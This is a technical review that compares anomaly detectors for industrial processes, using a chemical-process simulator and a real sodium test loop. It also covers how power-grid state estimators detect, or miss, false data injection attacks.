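Researchers test many industrial detectors only on simulators because they are cheap to run and safe to attack. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested eleven detectors on a simulated chemical process and a working sodium loop to find out how well simulator results carry over to a real plant. The simulated attacks followed the same design on both, and the detectors could flag at most 0.1% of normal samples. The best classical detectors flagged every attack sample in six of seven attacks on the simulator and in five of the same seven on the sodium loop. The neural networks did well on some attacks in the simulator but flagged at most 12% of the samples in any attack on the sodium loop.

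### Two processes and eleven detectors

The simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel modelled on a real industrial process in 1993. According to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), it involves eight chemical components and five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Blakely recorded 53 channels of sensor readings and commands from it.

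The real plant, which has 143 channels, is a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, a coolant for some nuclear reactors. Blakely works at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois but does not name the loop in the paper. An earlier Argonne study, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), used the laboratory's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which reproduces conditions in a sodium-cooled reactor without radioactive material. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) describes how that loop cleans its sodium. Pumps send a small part of the flow to a "cold trap", which cools the sodium to just above its freezing point. Impurities dissolve less well in cold sodium, so they settle on a steel mesh.

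In both Argonne studies, the attacks changed only copies of recorded data. Blakely and colleagues point out that this gave them much more freedom than attacking a real molten-sodium facility would have. They also knew exactly what the plant had been doing during each simulated attack.

The chemical process and the sodium loop are more comparable than they may seem, because the seven attacks that Blakely ran on both altered only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and damper positions, or commands to equipment such as pumps and valves. None of them altered the simulator's chemical analysers.

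All eleven detectors trained on normal data only.

| Family | Detectors | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Hotelling's T², principal component analysis (PCA), isolation forest, change-point detection | Unusual combinations of readings or unusually fast changes |
| Neural | Autoencoder, long short-term memory network | Readings that the network reconstructs or predicts badly |
| Dependency | Bayesian network, dependency-violation detector | Broken statistical relationships between sensors |
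| Causal | DYNOTEARS, NTS-NOTEARS, PCMCI+ | Changes in a learned map of which sensors influence which |

Hotelling's T² measures how far a set of readings x lies from its normal average μ, allowing for how the sensors usually vary together:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how closely it follows the others. PCA works much like an autoencoder but uses linear relationships. It describes normal data with a few combinations of sensors and flags readings that those combinations reproduce badly. Process engineers have used both methods for decades. Blakely did not test two-class support vector machines, random forests or gradient boosting, so the results do not apply to detectors trained on labelled attacks.

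### The same attacks at four levels of severity

Earlier comparisons used each process's own faults, so a detector could have done worse on the real plant because of the plant itself or because its faults were harder to detect. Blakely removed the second possibility by defining each attack, or "disturbance", by what an instrument does, such as measuring a flow, and scaling it to that instrument's range. This kept the attack design the same on both processes, although the actual sizes differed. Two of the nine disturbances needed equipment that the simulator lacks, so the comparison used the other seven.

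Each disturbance came in four levels of severity.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Where the false values lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The usual range of each reading | Where readings normally are |
| 2 | Also the physics of the process and how its readings are linked | Often far from normal, but within each channel's limits |
| 3 | The same, but the attacker accepts more risk of discovery | Mostly close to the limits |
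| 4 | Nothing | Possibly beyond the limits |

The levels describe how false values spread over many attacks, so a single value at level 1 can be larger than one at level 3. In a simulator channel that Blakely gives as an example, values at level 2 spread about three times as widely as normal readings. The term "physics" is also too strong for these levels, because most of the limits come from the recorded data rather than engineering calculations, and the equipment may not be able to reach every value within them.

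Blakely concentrates on level 2 because a fixed-limit alarm cannot help there, and a plant would have to rely on a better detector. At level 4, the main tests brought out-of-limit values back within the limits, which made the most severe attacks somewhat milder than described.

### How many alarms does 0.1% allow?

Because rare attacks make false alarms outnumber real ones, Blakely fixed the false-positive rate before seeing any results and then measured recall at that rate. The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector makes a decision:

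false alarms per day = false-positive rate × decisions per day

A detector that checks a plant every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about nine false alarms a day. Blakely's data had one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, which gives about three false alarms a day at 0.1% and 29 at 1%. A control room might be able to investigate three a day, but Blakely leaves that judgement to each site.

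At the same limit, a detector that produces scores less often raises fewer false alarms. The long short-term memory network produced about one score for every twenty samples, so at 0.1% it would raise about one false alarm a week.

A plant might also see more false alarms than these figures suggest, because Blakely measured the false-positive rate on normal data from the training period, which the detectors had already seen. Normal readings can shift after training, as they did at the SWaT water plant. The rates therefore show how well the detectors separated attacks from familiar operation, but not how well the thresholds would work on later data.

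### Detection on the simulator and on the plant

The table gives recall at level 2 and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each cell lists the simulator first and the sodium plant second. A dash means the disturbance could not run on the simulator. The table leaves out replayed readings, on which every family had a recall of 0.00 on both processes.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
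|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flows | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Linked readings shifted together | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
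| Less precise, noisier readings | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Slow drift with gaps in the data | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| Several temperatures shifted together | – / 1.00 | – / 0.12 | – / 0.02 | – / 1.00 |
| Sensors stuck at an unusual value | – / 1.00 | – / 0.10 | – / 0.02 | – / 0.00 |

Averaged over the seven shared disturbances, including replay, recall was lower on the plant than on the simulator for all four families. It fell from 0.86 to 0.72 for the classical family, from 0.49 to 0.04 for the neural family, from 0.69 to 0.15 for the dependency family and from 0.83 to 0.29 for the causal family. The classical family's whole loss came from the flow oscillation. Simulator results would have predicted how the best classical detectors do on the plant fairly well for six of the seven disturbances, but they would have been badly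 misleading for most of the other detectors.

These figures overstate how well all four families perform, because each one comes from whichever family member did best on that disturbance. The classical family benefits most because it has four members, while the others have two each. (Blakely left out PCMCI+ because it produced too few distinct scores for a 0.1% limit.) An operator does not know which attack is coming and would have to run all four classical detectors at once, which would produce up to twelve false alarms a day if the alarms fell at different times. Some of the causal and neural figures also depended on chance, changing noticeably when Blakely dropped one of the five training runs.

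Blakely calculates recall over samples rather than attacks, so a recall of 10% could mean that the detector flagged twelve samples in every attacked hour, or that it flagged all of one attack and missed nine others.

The detectors probably missed the replayed readings because a replay consists of real data recorded during normal operation. Little about it looks unusual unless the detector can compare it with something the attacker did not replay.

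The stuck sensors show why Blakely fixed the false-positive rate. The autoencoder had a high AUC on this disturbance, 0.965, but at the 0.1% limit the better of the two neural networks caught only 10% of the samples at level 2.

### Blind spots inside the classical family

Change-point detection scores how quickly and how irregularly readings change. A constant shift doesn't alter the differences between successive samples, and on the plant this detector had an AUC of 0.500 for linked readings that shifted together. For stuck sensors its AUC was about 0.44, because a stuck reading varies less than a healthy one with ordinary noise. PCA, which compares the readings themselves, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same disturbance. Change-point detection also had an AUC of 1.000 on four other disturbances, so an average over all nine would hide both its strengths and its weaknesses.

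The choice of classical detectors strongly affected the study's results. In the April 2026 slides *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely planned to test eight detectors and expected the five main ones to be insensitive to disturbances that look acceptable at each moment but add up over time. The final paper added Hotelling's T², PCA and isolation forest. At least two of the perfect scores on the plant, for shifted linked readings and stuck sensors, must have come from these additions, since change-point detection could not separate either disturbance from normal operation.

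### What a simple limit alarm catches

Blakely also tested an alarm that sounds only when a sensor leaves its permitted range. For this test, Blakely left out-of-range values as they were. The alarm never sounded during normal operation, but it missed most of the attacks. Its recall on stuck sensors was zero at levels 1 and 2, 0.667 at level 3 and 0.833 at level 4. Across the eight disturbances that affect a sensor with limits, median recall was zero up to level 3 and 0.109 at level 4. The alarm could not detect the false setpoint changes because it does not check commands.

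The results at levels 1 and 2 are zero because the design keeps false values within the limits at those levels. The poor result at level 4 is more surprising, but even an attacker who ignores the limits often stays within them, because level 4 widens the range of possible values without making every value extreme.

Simple checks have done better elsewhere. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, found that rules such as a minimum and maximum for each process value, or a limit on how fast it can change, could match much more complex detectors on four industrial datasets. But Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, list an F1 of only 0.231 for a sensor-range check on SWaT, compared with 0.218 for random scores and 0.833 for PCA. A range check works well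 when a dataset contains impossible values, like some of the false pressures in the gas-pipeline data. It is still worth running, because it takes almost no effort and gives a baseline that any learned detector should beat.

### A similar ranking with different detection rates

Detectors can rank in roughly the same order on two plants even when most of them perform much worse on one than on the other. In an invented example, four detectors have recalls of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 on a simulator and 0.20, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.01 on a real plant. Average recall falls from 0.65 to 0.11, but only the second and third detectors swap ranks.

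Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of detectors. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four detectors form six pairs. Five pairs keep their order here and one reverses, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The value of τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite rankings.

Blakely ranked the detectors by their median results across disturbances and severity levels. At the 0.1% limit, the tie-corrected Kendall's τ was 0.54, and about 22% of pairs of detectors were in the opposite order. Agreement was positive at all five false-positive rates tested and for each of the seven disturbances.

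The evidence for this agreement is still modest. When Blakely randomly reassigned the detectors' names, average agreement was as strong as the observed agreement about once in 41 tries. At level 2 alone, agreement drops to 0.23, and agreement that strong would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one. An engineer might reasonably use a simulator to choose which detectors to try first, but would need the plant's own data to find out how many attacks they catch.

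The ranking changed more between attacks than between processes. For different disturbances on the same process, the median τ was 0.42 on the sodium plant and 0.48 on the simulator. For the same disturbance on the two processes, it was 0.60. If this holds elsewhere, testing the expected attacks on a different plant may be a better guide than testing other attacks on the plant to be protected.

### Thirty methods on process faults

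Other researchers had already found a gap between simulated and real data, using faults instead of attacks. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on real distillation data. The real data come from a single small plant at the Technical University of Munich, which ran with three different sets of chemicals, although Blakely describes them as coming from two pilot plants. The faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator mistakes. Some occurred naturally, and the team caused others on purpose.

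The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real data. No method exceeded 0.718 on any of the real datasets.

| Real data | Average F1 | Best deep method | Best classical method | F1 of a constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.433 | 0.40 |
| Butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.588 | 0.58 |
| Poly(oxymethylene) ethers | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.666 | 0.53 |

The last column is calculated from the share of faulty samples in each test set, which ranged from 25% to 41%. It uses the ordinary formula for F1, whereas Hartung and colleagues used a version that gives credit for overlapping periods and penalises an alarm that spans several faults, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, a constant alarm scores so well by the ordinary formula that an F1 near 0.6 is little help in judging whether a control room could tolerate the detector. Recall at a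 fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem.

The two studies disagree about neural networks. In Munich, Hartung and colleagues found that the best deep method beat the best classical one on all three real datasets, while at Argonne, Blakely found that the neural family was the weakest. Each study tested more methods of the kind that did better, with 26 deep and four classical methods in Munich and four classical and two neural detectors at Argonne. Hartung and colleagues also searched for good settings for up to 24 hours per method, whereas Blakely chose the neural networks' own settings once and did not tune them. Differences in faults and measures may also have contributed, so neither result settles whether neural networks are better on real plants.

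The ranking of methods was also much less stable in an earlier test on the Munich plant. Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data*, ran 22 deep methods on water data from the plant and listed each one's rank on the simulator. The best method on the real data had ranked 21st on the simulator, and the second-best on the simulator ranked 21st on the real data. The rank correlation across all 22 methods works out at about −0.16, so the simulator's ranking was no help in predicting the ranking on the real data. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023) had recommended methods that reconstruct their input, based on the simulator alone, but hybrid methods did best on the water data. Blakely suggests that such rankings may have changed because the faults differed between the processes. That would fit the greater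 stability at Argonne, where the attack design stayed the same.

### Why did detection get worse?

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Faults in the real plant develop gradually, while the simulator's appear as sudden steps. The real plant's controllers partly compensate for faults, which hides them. Its sensors are also 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulator's.

Noise may help explain why Blakely's results differ between the simulator and the plant. Attack design and controller response are less likely explanations, because the same attack design ran on both processes and Blakely added the disturbances after recording, so no controller could react to them. Some detector settings may also have mattered. The causal detectors read at most 30 channels because larger maps take too long to learn. That is more than half of the simulator's 53 channels but only about a fifth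 of the plant's 143. A detector that does not read the altered instrument can easily miss the attack, which might explain part of the causal detectors' decline on the plant.

Blakely does not identify a cause, and the design makes it hard to find one because the chemical process is simulated and the sodium plant is real. Either the type of process or the use of a simulator could be responsible. Running the same attacks on a sodium loop and on a simulator of that loop would separate these two explanations.

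Adding attacks to recordings also makes the attacks less realistic. In the water-tank example, someone might change the record to show the pump off while the recorded level keeps rising. A detector could notice that contradiction, but a real attack would not produce it, because the level would fall once the pump stopped. A real controller might also reduce the visible effect of some attacks or make it last longer. Blakely concludes that the missing reaction could make detection either easier or harder. None of the disturbances was adapted to a detector, so the recall figures do not apply to an attacker who responds to one.

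### Larger neural networks and other plants

Blakely's neural networks were small. The autoencoder compressed its input to four numbers, and the long short-term memory network had a hidden layer of 40 units. Their poor results on the plant are not evidence against much larger networks, which might learn the plant's normal behaviour better.

Results with large pretrained models are mixed so far. These models learn from many kinds of time series and can then make predictions for a new plant without further training. Uray and colleagues tried one of them, TimesFM, on SWaT. When they passed its internal representations to an isolation forest, F1 was 0.480, far below the 0.833 for PCA. When they used TimesFM directly as a forecaster, F1 was close to zero. It adapted so quickly that its errors jumped when an anomaly began and ended but almost vanished in between. An alarm at the start could still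 be useful to an operator. Uray and colleagues also mention a study that reported strong results on many datasets with a different pretrained model, Chronos.

Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, found that the benefit of these models depends on the task. On simulated jet engines, a small convolutional autoencoder had an AUC of 0.957 for recognising engines close to failure, compared with 0.731 for a pretrained model about 10,000 times its size. On electricity meters with artificial errors, TimesFM narrowly had the highest AUC, at 0.724 compared with 0.704 for gradient boosting. Neither study adapted the pretrained models to its own data, and Wen and Chen did not test attacks. It is still unknown how a large model trained on a plant's own history would perform at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

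The sodium loop also ran unusually steadily. Blakely classified 96.4% of the record's 2,796 segments as steady operation, and the record contained no startups or shutdowns. Simple statistics work well when normal operation hardly changes. Blakely expects neural networks to outperform the classical detectors at plants that often start up, shut down or switch products, where "normal" depends on what the plant is doing, but the study could not test this.

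More real data would help. *NoBOOM*, a collection published in 2025, includes labelled recordings from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from laboratory and pilot plants. Researchers could use it to count the false alarms a detector raises on an industrial process, and add the same attack designs to its normal recordings.

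## Power-grid readings consistent with physics: what each detector can and cannot see

Grid operators have long been able to detect some false readings because the software that estimates a grid's condition also checks whether its readings agree with one another. False readings that are consistent with one another can pass this check. In simulations of a small test grid, a random forest that used the check's results and network data flagged 6% of such attacks and 6% of normal operation, so its alarms did not distinguish between the two. Tests that compared the estimate with its own recent history or with the grid's usual patterns did much better, though both had trouble detecting very slow manipulation on a larger grid.

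### How a control room estimates the state of a grid

A bus is a point in a grid where power lines, generators or consumers connect. Its voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle, which is the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. The magnitudes and angles at all buses make up the state of the grid. Engineers can calculate every power flow from this state, so an error in one angle distorts the estimated flows on the lines that meet at that bus.

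Conventional control-room instruments do not measure voltage angles. A program called a state estimator infers them from voltage magnitudes, line flows and the power entering or leaving each bus. Other software uses the estimate to calculate how much each generator should produce and to check whether the grid could withstand losing a line.

According to ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017), which apply to most of the Texas grid, a good estimate does not require readings from every node. Still, an estimator usually has far more readings than unknowns. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 readings on a simulated 14-bus grid with 27 unknowns: 14 voltage magnitudes and 13 voltage angles, since the angle at the reference bus is zero by definition.

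Meters are never perfectly accurate, so no state fits all 72 readings exactly. The estimator looks for the state x that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value it would have in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ gives accurate meters more weight. The equations are nonlinear, so the program starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It sometimes fails to converge, and ERCOT requires it to converge in 98% of runs each month.

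### The residual test

The residuals are the differences zᵢ − hᵢ(x) that remain at the best fit. The standard test raises an alarm when J, the weighted sum of their squares, exceeds a threshold. If meter errors are independent and follow a bell curve, J averages about the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. With 72 readings and 27 unknowns, J averages about 45, and a threshold of about 70 gives a 1% false-positive rate.

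Suppose one line brings power into a junction and two lines carry it out, each with a meter accurate to about 1 MW. The meters read 100 MW in, and 60 and 40 MW out. Then the 60 MW meter fails and reads 70 MW. The outgoing readings now total 110 MW, but they should match the 100 MW coming in. The best fit spreads the 10 MW mismatch evenly over the three meters, leaving a residual of 3.3 MW at each, so J is 3 × 3.33², or about 33. With three readings and two unknowns, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 6.6, so the detector raises an alarm.

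The test works here because a broken meter fails independently of the other two. The test measures only how well the readings agree. If an attacker replaces them with readings that agree with some other possible state of the grid, the estimator finds that state and fits the false readings as closely as it fitted the true ones. J stays at its normal level, and lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

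Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) exposed this weakness and named such attacks in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*. They assumed an attacker who knew the grid's current configuration and could alter readings from meters in physically protected places such as substations. Such an attacker could introduce errors into the estimate that existing tests for bad readings did not detect. They demonstrated this in simulations and also discussed the practical constraints that make the attacks less effective in the real world.

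Knowledge of the grid is one of those constraints. When Hoque and colleagues varied how much the simulated attacker knew, attacks based on partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, because they changed the readings a lot without making them consistent with each other. They also tried attacks based on a simplified linear model of the grid. The residual test of a full nonlinear estimator usually caught these unless the attacker knew at least half of the grid's layout.

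The test could not detect the attack when the attacker had full knowledge. In the nonlinear simulation, J averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack, and the AUC was 0.51, although the estimated angle at one bus was wrong by 4°. A companion test for any single reading with an unusually large residual also failed to detect the attack.

### Two test grids from 1962

Much of the research on these attacks uses two standard grids. The University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999) describes the smaller one as part of the American Electric Power system in the Midwest in February 1962. It has 5 generators and 11 loads, according to ICSEG's *IEEE 14-Bus System*. The larger one has 118 buses and represents the same company's system in December 1962. ICSEG's *IEEE 118-Bus System* lists 19 generators, 177 lines and 91 loads for it.

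Using the same two grids makes studies easier to compare, but neither is much like a modern grid. According to the University of Washington's page, the 14-bus data contain no line-flow limits, and the grid has low voltages and far too many voltage-control devices by the standards of the 1990s. Each case describes a single moment, so researchers also have to invent the minute-by-minute changes in demand or borrow them from elsewhere.

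### What message headers reveal

A detector could also monitor the network instead of the physics. Hoque and colleagues tested this on recorded traffic from IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. They call the traffic real, but Matoušek, Ryšavý and Grofčík (2022), in *ICS Dataset for Smart Grid Anomaly Detection*, say it came partly from real devices and partly from virtual applications.

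The recordings contain message headers but not the reported values. Hoque and colleagues divided them into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of them from attacks, and gave a random forest only network features.

| Attack | Type | Attack windows | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked reports | Structural | 65 | 0.98 |
| Replayed messages | Structural | 105 | 0.87 |
| Interception between two devices | Altered meaning | 207 | 0.35 |
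| Impersonation of a device | Altered meaning | 148 | 0.32 |
| Changed values | Altered meaning | 112 | 0.11 |

The false-positive rate was 2.4%, or about 17 false alarms a day. Hoque and colleagues say a control room would need a much lower rate.

The structural attacks are visible in message headers because they change which messages appear on the network and how often, but changing a value leaves the header the same. Hoque and colleagues looked for subtler traces by modeling the messages' types and stated causes. None of the attacks introduced a new combination of type and cause, and only interception made the messages noticeably more unusual. The researchers concluded that no method restricted to the network data could recover the altered values.

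Part of the failure, however, came from the choice of features. Despite its name, the "command-transition" model uses formulas that measure how common each kind of message is, not which message follows which. *Accurate Automata-Based Detection of Cyber Threats in Smart Grid Communication* (Havlena, Matoušek and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that also reads only headers but does use message order. It learns which sequences of messages two devices normally exchange and how often. On what appear to be the same recordings, it caught the impersonation attack because the headers showed duplicate confirmation messages. It also caught both replays and both cases of blocked reports, but only one of three interceptions and neither of the two attacks that changed values.

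Havlena and colleagues counted an attack as detected if a single five-minute window raised an alarm. By that count the forest, which flagged about 47 impersonation windows, would have detected the attack too, so these results do not mean that their detector flagged more windows than the forest. But their detector raised no false alarms in any of these recordings. The impersonation attack therefore left a clear trace in the headers, which the forest's summary of each window mostly lost.

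The results for changed values better support Hoque and colleagues' conclusion. Both detectors did badly, as expected, since neither reads the values. "Invisible" is still slightly too strong, because the forest's recall of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.18, which is above its false-positive rate. The attack may have disturbed the traffic slightly in some other way.

### Network data, residuals or both

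Hoque and colleagues tested which data reveal which attacks on the 14-bus grid, where they controlled both the true state and the attack. They used the simplified linear model of the grid and added simulated network features. Of the three kinds of attack, the structural attack disturbed the network features but left the readings unchanged, the naive value attack changed some readings without regard to the others, and the stealthy attack changed readings to fit another possible state of the grid.

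One detector was trained on network features, one on the residuals and one on both. Each had a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal windows. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Input | Recall, structural | Recall, naive values | Recall, stealthy values | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.062 |

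Combining the inputs let one detector catch both of the first two kinds of attack. It did not help with stealthy values, which the combined detector flagged no more often than normal windows (balanced accuracy 0.50).

The size of the residuals explains the difference between the two value attacks. Naive changes made the residuals about 17 times larger than normal, while stealthy ones left their size unchanged to two significant figures.

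Much of this table follows from how the team built the simulation. The structural attack appeared only in the network features and the value attacks only in the readings, so a detector given the wrong input could not detect the attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore describe the network part as a consistency check, not as independent evidence. A real attacker has to get into the network before changing a reading and may leave traces there, as the duplicate confirmations show.

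### Watching for change and for unusual states

Hoque and colleagues then tried two tests that use the estimated state instead of the residuals. For these tests, they switched to the full nonlinear estimator and let demand vary over time.

One test watches for change over time. It forecasts the next value of an estimated angle from its current level and trend, and calculates

surprise = (estimate − forecast) / usual forecast error

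The detector adds up the differences between its forecasts and the readings, so several small ones can together trigger an alarm. A sudden false shift produces a large difference at once. When the shift is gradual, each forecast starts from estimates that are already slightly wrong, and the false movement becomes part of the trend, which keeps the differences small. *Can Predictive Filters Detect Gradually Ramping False Data Injection Attacks Against PMUs?* (2019) found the same with synchronised grid sensors, where accurate forecasts exposed sudden attacks but not gradual ones.

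The other test measures how far the estimate lies from the usual pattern of grid states. When demand rises across a region, the voltages and angles at many buses move together, so normal states occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones. The test describes that part with principal component analysis, the method that also did well on the sodium plant. If q is the estimated state, with each variable rescaled to its normal average and spread, and Pq is the nearest state that fits the pattern, the score is

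distance = ‖q − Pq‖

This distance depends on the current size of the false shift, not on how quickly it grew. The test adds up unusual distances over time before raising an alarm.

Using only normal data, Hoque and colleagues chose six components for the 14-bus grid, which has 27 state variables, and eight for the 118-bus grid, which has 235. On the smaller grid, anything from four to twenty components worked. With three or fewer, the pattern was too simple to describe normal changes in demand. With all 27, every possible state fits the pattern, so the distance is always zero and the test detects nothing. Hoque and colleagues learned the pattern from estimated states because an operator never sees the true ones.

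The table gives the share of attacks detected, with 50 simulated attacks for each figure.

| Manipulation | Change over time, 14 buses | Usual pattern, 14 buses | Change over time, 118 buses | Usual pattern, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Slowest tested | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The residual test would have caught these attacks only through chance alarms, so the improvement is large. But on the larger grid, the pattern test missed the slowest manipulation about half the time, and the test for change missed it most of the time.

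In the hardest case, the pattern test's advantage over the test for change is larger than the detection rates suggest, because it also raised fewer false alarms. The pattern test flagged 24 of 50 attacked recordings and 1 of 90 normal ones. The test for change flagged 7 of 50 attacked recordings and 6 of 90 normal ones, so it was hardly better than chance. Together, the two tests detected 40% of the attacks, fewer than the pattern test alone, probably because the shared threshold had to be high enough to limit false alarms from both.

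The pattern test did worse on the larger grid, although a calculation that assumed ideal noise had predicted it would catch nearly every attack, even the slowest. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the false shift had not grown large enough to detect by the time the recording ended, but they did not measure how large it would have to be on this grid. If they are right, the attacks that were hardest to detect were also those that had shifted the estimate least when the recordings ended, and the test might have caught more of them in longer recordings.

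The target for both tests was a false alarm in 5% of normal recordings. Each recording on the 118-bus grid had 40 steps, so this is about one false alarm in 800 steps. If the estimator ran once a minute, each test would raise nearly two false alarms a day. A real grid might produce more, because Hoque and colleagues simulated the demand. A storm or a line out for repair can put a grid into an unusual state without any attack, as the fire crew's hydrant did to the water tank.

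### Is the limit in the data or in the detector?

Hoque and colleagues conclude that a detector's input, not its model, determines what it can detect, and that "no better model" can overcome this limit. They argue that no function of the input can recover a quantity the input does not contain. This is correct, as the two identical windows from the water tank illustrate, but it applies only where the information is actually missing.

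To calculate residuals, the estimator subtracts everything that the fitted state explains from the readings. The residuals show how well the readings agree, but hardly anything about which state they describe. The detector's designers removed that information by using residuals. The raw readings still contain it, and every control room that can calculate residuals also has the raw readings.

In another experiment in the same paper, Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on raw readings from the 14-bus grid, half of them normal and half with stealthy attacks of the same kind. It had a macro-F1 of 0.97 on one split of the data and averaged 0.95 over 15 splits. So their claim that "stealthy FDI defeats all three views" is true of the three inputs they compared, but not of all the data an operator has.

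Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) report similar results in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*. They trained a neural network, a support vector machine and XGBoost on raw readings that included stealthy attacks of the kind Liu, Ning and Reiter described. All three had an F1 of at least 0.96 on new examples from both the 14-bus and the 118-bus grid.

The test attacks resembled the training attacks, as they usually do in gas-pipeline tests. Hoque and colleagues' forest did much worse against attacks adapted to it. Their results still show that the stealthy readings contained something to detect.

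A stealthy attack makes a grid in one state look like a grid in another. A grid that really is in the reported state could produce the same readings, so a detector has to judge how likely that state is. The residual test cannot do this because it accepts every possible state equally. The test for change checks whether the grid could have moved to that state since the last few estimates, and the pattern test checks whether the grid's buses normally take those values together. A forest trained on raw readings learns something similar from its examples.

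None of these detectors helps if the false state is plausible by every measure they use. Hoque and colleagues calculated that most of a false shift in a single state variable falls outside the usual pattern, which makes the shift hard to hide. They did not simulate an attacker who changes several variables to stay within the pattern, and they list this as an open problem.

### Readings that fit too well

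In another case, a different decision rule was enough to detect attacks, without new data. On both grids, Liu, Wu and Liu tested three published methods of generating false readings with neural networks trained on a grid's past data. The standard residual test flagged between 1% and 5% of the false readings, about as often as it flagged normal ones.

But the generated readings fitted the grid model suspiciously well, because they contained too little of the random error that real meters add. The median J was 4 to 44 times lower than in normal operation. The standard test missed this because it only raises an alarm when J is too high.

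Liu, Wu and Liu therefore added a lower threshold, so that the alarm also sounded when J was unusually small. The revised test detected 89% to 99% of the generated readings, with a false-positive rate of about 4%. It needed no examples of attacks and used only J, which the control room already calculates.

Several more complex detectors did worse. An isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and an autoencoder, all trained on normal residuals, flagged at most 6% of the attacks when each was set to flag 5% of normal data. Such methods can score very small residuals as more normal than actual normal residuals. A support vector machine trained on labelled examples of normal and attack data had an F1 of at least 0.98 on the same residuals, so they did contain enough information to detect the attacks.

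The classifiers that Liu, Wu and Liu trained on raw readings did not reliably recognise the generated attacks. The neural network had an F1 of zero in all six combinations of attack and grid, and the support vector machine scored zero in four. XGBoost scored between 0.52 and 0.69, but a program that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.67 on this test.

*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) checked whether the low values of J persist when the grid's connections change. Across four layouts of the 14-bus grid, J was typically about 41 in normal operation and about 8 under attack. Despite the small residuals, the median error in the estimated flow on the line the attack affected most was 4.9 MW, or about 16% of the flow, compared with 0.3 MW in normal operation.

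With the lower threshold, detection fell to between 70% and 88% when Liu, Wu and Liu simulated meter errors that were correlated or not normally distributed. They did not consider attackers who adapt to the new test. The lower threshold would also not help against the stealthy attacks in Hoque and colleagues' experiments, because those attacks did not change J.

### One reading that the attacker cannot change

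A measurement outside the attacker's reach would be a more dependable source of information. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, used the 14-bus grid to compare tests that judge each set of readings separately with tests that use the way generators and power flows respond to one another over time. An attack on the readings could escape the first kind of test, but the second kind could always detect it with one exact measurement of a bus angle or a generator's rotor angle.

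This mathematical result assumes a linear model with known parameters and no noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that control rooms historically lacked the fast communication links and accurate dynamic models that such a test needs. They add that newer sensors, which measure angles directly, make the test more realistic. Those sensors still have errors, so a small or slow enough manipulation could remain within the noise. An operator would also have to protect the chosen sensor and its connection to the control room, because a false angle reading would remove the advantage.

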